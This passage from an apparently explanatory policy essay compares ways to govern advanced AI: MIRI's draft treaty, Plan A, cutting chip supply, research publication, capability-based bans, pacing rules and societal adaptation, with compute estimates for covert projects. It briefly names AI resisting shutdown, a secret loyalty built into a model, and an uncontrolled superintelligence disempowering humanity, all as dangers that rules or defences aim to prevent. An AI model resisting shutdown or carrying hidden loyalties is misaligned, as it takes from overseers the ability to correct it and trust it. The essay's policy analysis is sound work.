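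Another participant went further and suggested that the United States, its allies and China destroy many of their existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines used in those factories. If the agreement then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. China's experience suggests this is plausible. Another commenter cites a Reuters report that former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines, had built a prototype in China by 2025, but it had not yet produced a working chip. Those engineers also had the advantage of having learned their trade in an existing industry.

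The AI Futures Project thinks this idea might be at least as good as Plan A, but worries that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world without large data centres. The participant who proposed the idea replied that most AI chips fail after about five years and that a covert project would have nowhere to buy new ones.

That reply works only if algorithms also slow down. In a year, 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. If a dangerous system takes 10^28 FLOP today and efficiency triples every year, the project has to wait only two years. If efficiency triples only every three years, the project has to wait six years, by which time most of its chips would have failed.

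### Two dangerous systems under the three designs

Suppose a dangerous system needs 10^28 FLOP, which would take about 900,000 H100s a year. Or suppose Byrnes is right and it needs only ten H100s for two weeks, about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The table shows who could build the system in each case.

| Design | System that takes 10^28 FLOP | System that takes ten H100s |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | A covert state project, after a wait | Anyone who learns the method |
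| Plan A | Licensed companies, if governments allow it, and a large covert state project | Anyone who reads the published research |
| Cutting chip supply | Companies that already own large clusters, unless governments monitor or remove them, and a covert state project | Anyone who learns the method, which researchers may legally look for |

MIRI's draft leaves the fewest actors able to build the large system. If its ban on research cut the rate of algorithmic progress to a third, a covert project would have to wait 18 months to 12 years, rather than the six months to four years estimated earlier.

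Plan A does worse by this measure. A hidden project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the AI Futures Project's median estimate, could do the run straight away if it used all its chips. That estimate is for a later date than MIRI's. The plan relies instead on legal developers staying ahead, which would not protect against a system that nobody can control.

Cutting chip supply has little effect on the large system unless governments also control existing chips, because the hardware OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could finish the run in about six months.

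None of the three designs can contain the small system once its method is public. The hardware and the training run would fall below all of MIRI's limits, so only the ban on research applies, and it has to stop anyone from discovering the method. That would be difficult because the ban is the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, but the other designs don't attempt it. Cutting chip supply might make things worse by giving researchers a reason to look for methods that need less compute.

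### Whether to publish research

Plan A would have companies publish their training code, model designs and experimental results. Outsiders could rerun the experiments, though nobody could inspect a model's parameters or customers' data.

Secrecy makes AI companies harder to assess from outside. In Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher describes preparing a report on the risk that companies lose control of their AI. The assessors had to show in advance why each question mattered. They could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that humans can't read, but they couldn't just ask a company to describe its training in detail. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could see all of them.

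The METR researcher argues that with open research, scientists could work out together which practices are dangerous and see who uses them. Rules would not have to cover every case in advance, because researchers at rival companies would recognise a violation and have good reason to report it. Companies would also find it harder to build a secret loyalty into a model that an army or a government relies on. But companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

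The main objection is that publication also spreads any method for building dangerous AI with little compute. One participant in the discussion of Plan A thinks researchers will probably find such a method if they can communicate freely, and notes that Google published the Transformer, which its competitors then built their companies on. This participant would restrict AI research as governments restrict nuclear secrets. Only people with security clearance could see the research, and the US and China would place officials in each other's labs. Another worry is that people could use newly published techniques to improve open-weight models they have already downloaded.

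The AI Futures Project replies that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether a company's safety claims are true. Private mutual inspections would still reveal any efficient method to both governments, but deterring two governments is easier than deterring everyone who has a few chips.

Whether to publish research on algorithms depends largely on how much compute a dangerous system needs. If it takes a million chips, few readers of a paper could use what they learned, and publication mostly helps inspectors. If it takes ten, one paper could be enough for thousands of people to build the system. Published research can't be taken back, so while the compute requirement is unknown, governments have good reason to share research with inspectors first and widen access gradually. Research on safety and on the dangers of existing models could be public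 from the start.

### Rules that don't depend on the size of a training run

A law can ban AI systems based on what they are able to do, regardless of how much compute they took. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. People who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

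The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The agency would look for dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out cyberattacks without authorisation, and supervise their removal. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, treats the ability to resist shutdown as sufficient grounds for a ban.

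This definition covers a system trained on ten chips as well as one trained on a million, which no compute threshold does. But inspectors can test what a system does only once it exists, whereas they can count chips before a run begins. MIRI prefers a conservative compute limit partly because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. Some people will also say the bill's broad wording covers models already in use. The two approaches would work better together, with a compute limit to stop large runs in advance and a capability rule to make small ones illegal too.

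Other rules would slow companies without capping their training runs. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international efforts to pace AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* then set out several options for domestic law. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their chips only to serve customers.

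A longer-lasting rule would reserve shares of each company's compute for different uses. For example, a company might have to use 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish most of their work with the 25%. A company that used that share to improve its models would then be giving the results to its competitors. Companies also couldn't train on customers' data or buy data that other firms had generated with AI, because either would let them use the 70% for research.

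Unlike a cap on run size, this rule limits experiments, so it could slow research that reduces the compute dangerous systems need. It would not stop that research. Five per cent of the hardware OpenAI used at the end of 2025 is 85,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, not much less than in the largest training runs of 2026.

Governments could instead let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then have each new model before the company could use it to build the next one. The rule would also have the most effect when AI is improving fastest. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development could accept the rule, because they would expect it to burden companies little.

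The AI Futures Project would most like governments to limit risk itself, if they could do it well. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the chance that its activities cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. The group's example is a limit of about 1% a month for each of three companies, which adds up to a risk of roughly 40% over 18 months, compared with 75% at full speed. The group calls this enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The estimates would also be subjective, so companies would lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a firm it disliked.

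All these pacing rules apply to companies that the government already knows about. The AI Futures Project argues that the rules would also slow China, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. The rules would do almost nothing to stop a small group that had found its own way to build a dangerous system with ten chips.

### Using the time to prepare

If a restriction can only delay a capability, governments can use the delay to make the capability less harmful. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for much the same interval as Heim and Pilz's "critical period". In 2025 Toner argued that preparing during this period is more realistic than trying to stop the capability from spreading, and needs less intrusive surveillance.

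Jamie Bernardi and colleagues made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and look for ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them or repair the damage. For instance, a government could pay to fix software flaws before hackers have strong models, and hospitals could keep backups to recover quickly from an attack.

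The buffer may last years if people have to train a model themselves, but only months if a company publishes a model's parameters. Governments that want time to prepare therefore have a reason to delay the publication of dangerous models, even if they can't stop anyone from training them.

Defences don't depend on catching every violator. Repaired software stays repaired after a treaty collapses, and it resists attacks from covert projects as well as from known companies. Defences are also useful if the compute estimates turn out to be wrong.

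MIRI considers defences worthwhile but insufficient. It expects AI to produce at least one technology, possibly biological weapons, that is cheap to attack with and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, as it may in computer security, attackers could have the advantage for a while. Patched software and vaccine stockpiles might achieve very little against a superintelligence that nobody controls. If such a system needs only a few chips, the most important preparation is learning how to make it safe before someone builds it.
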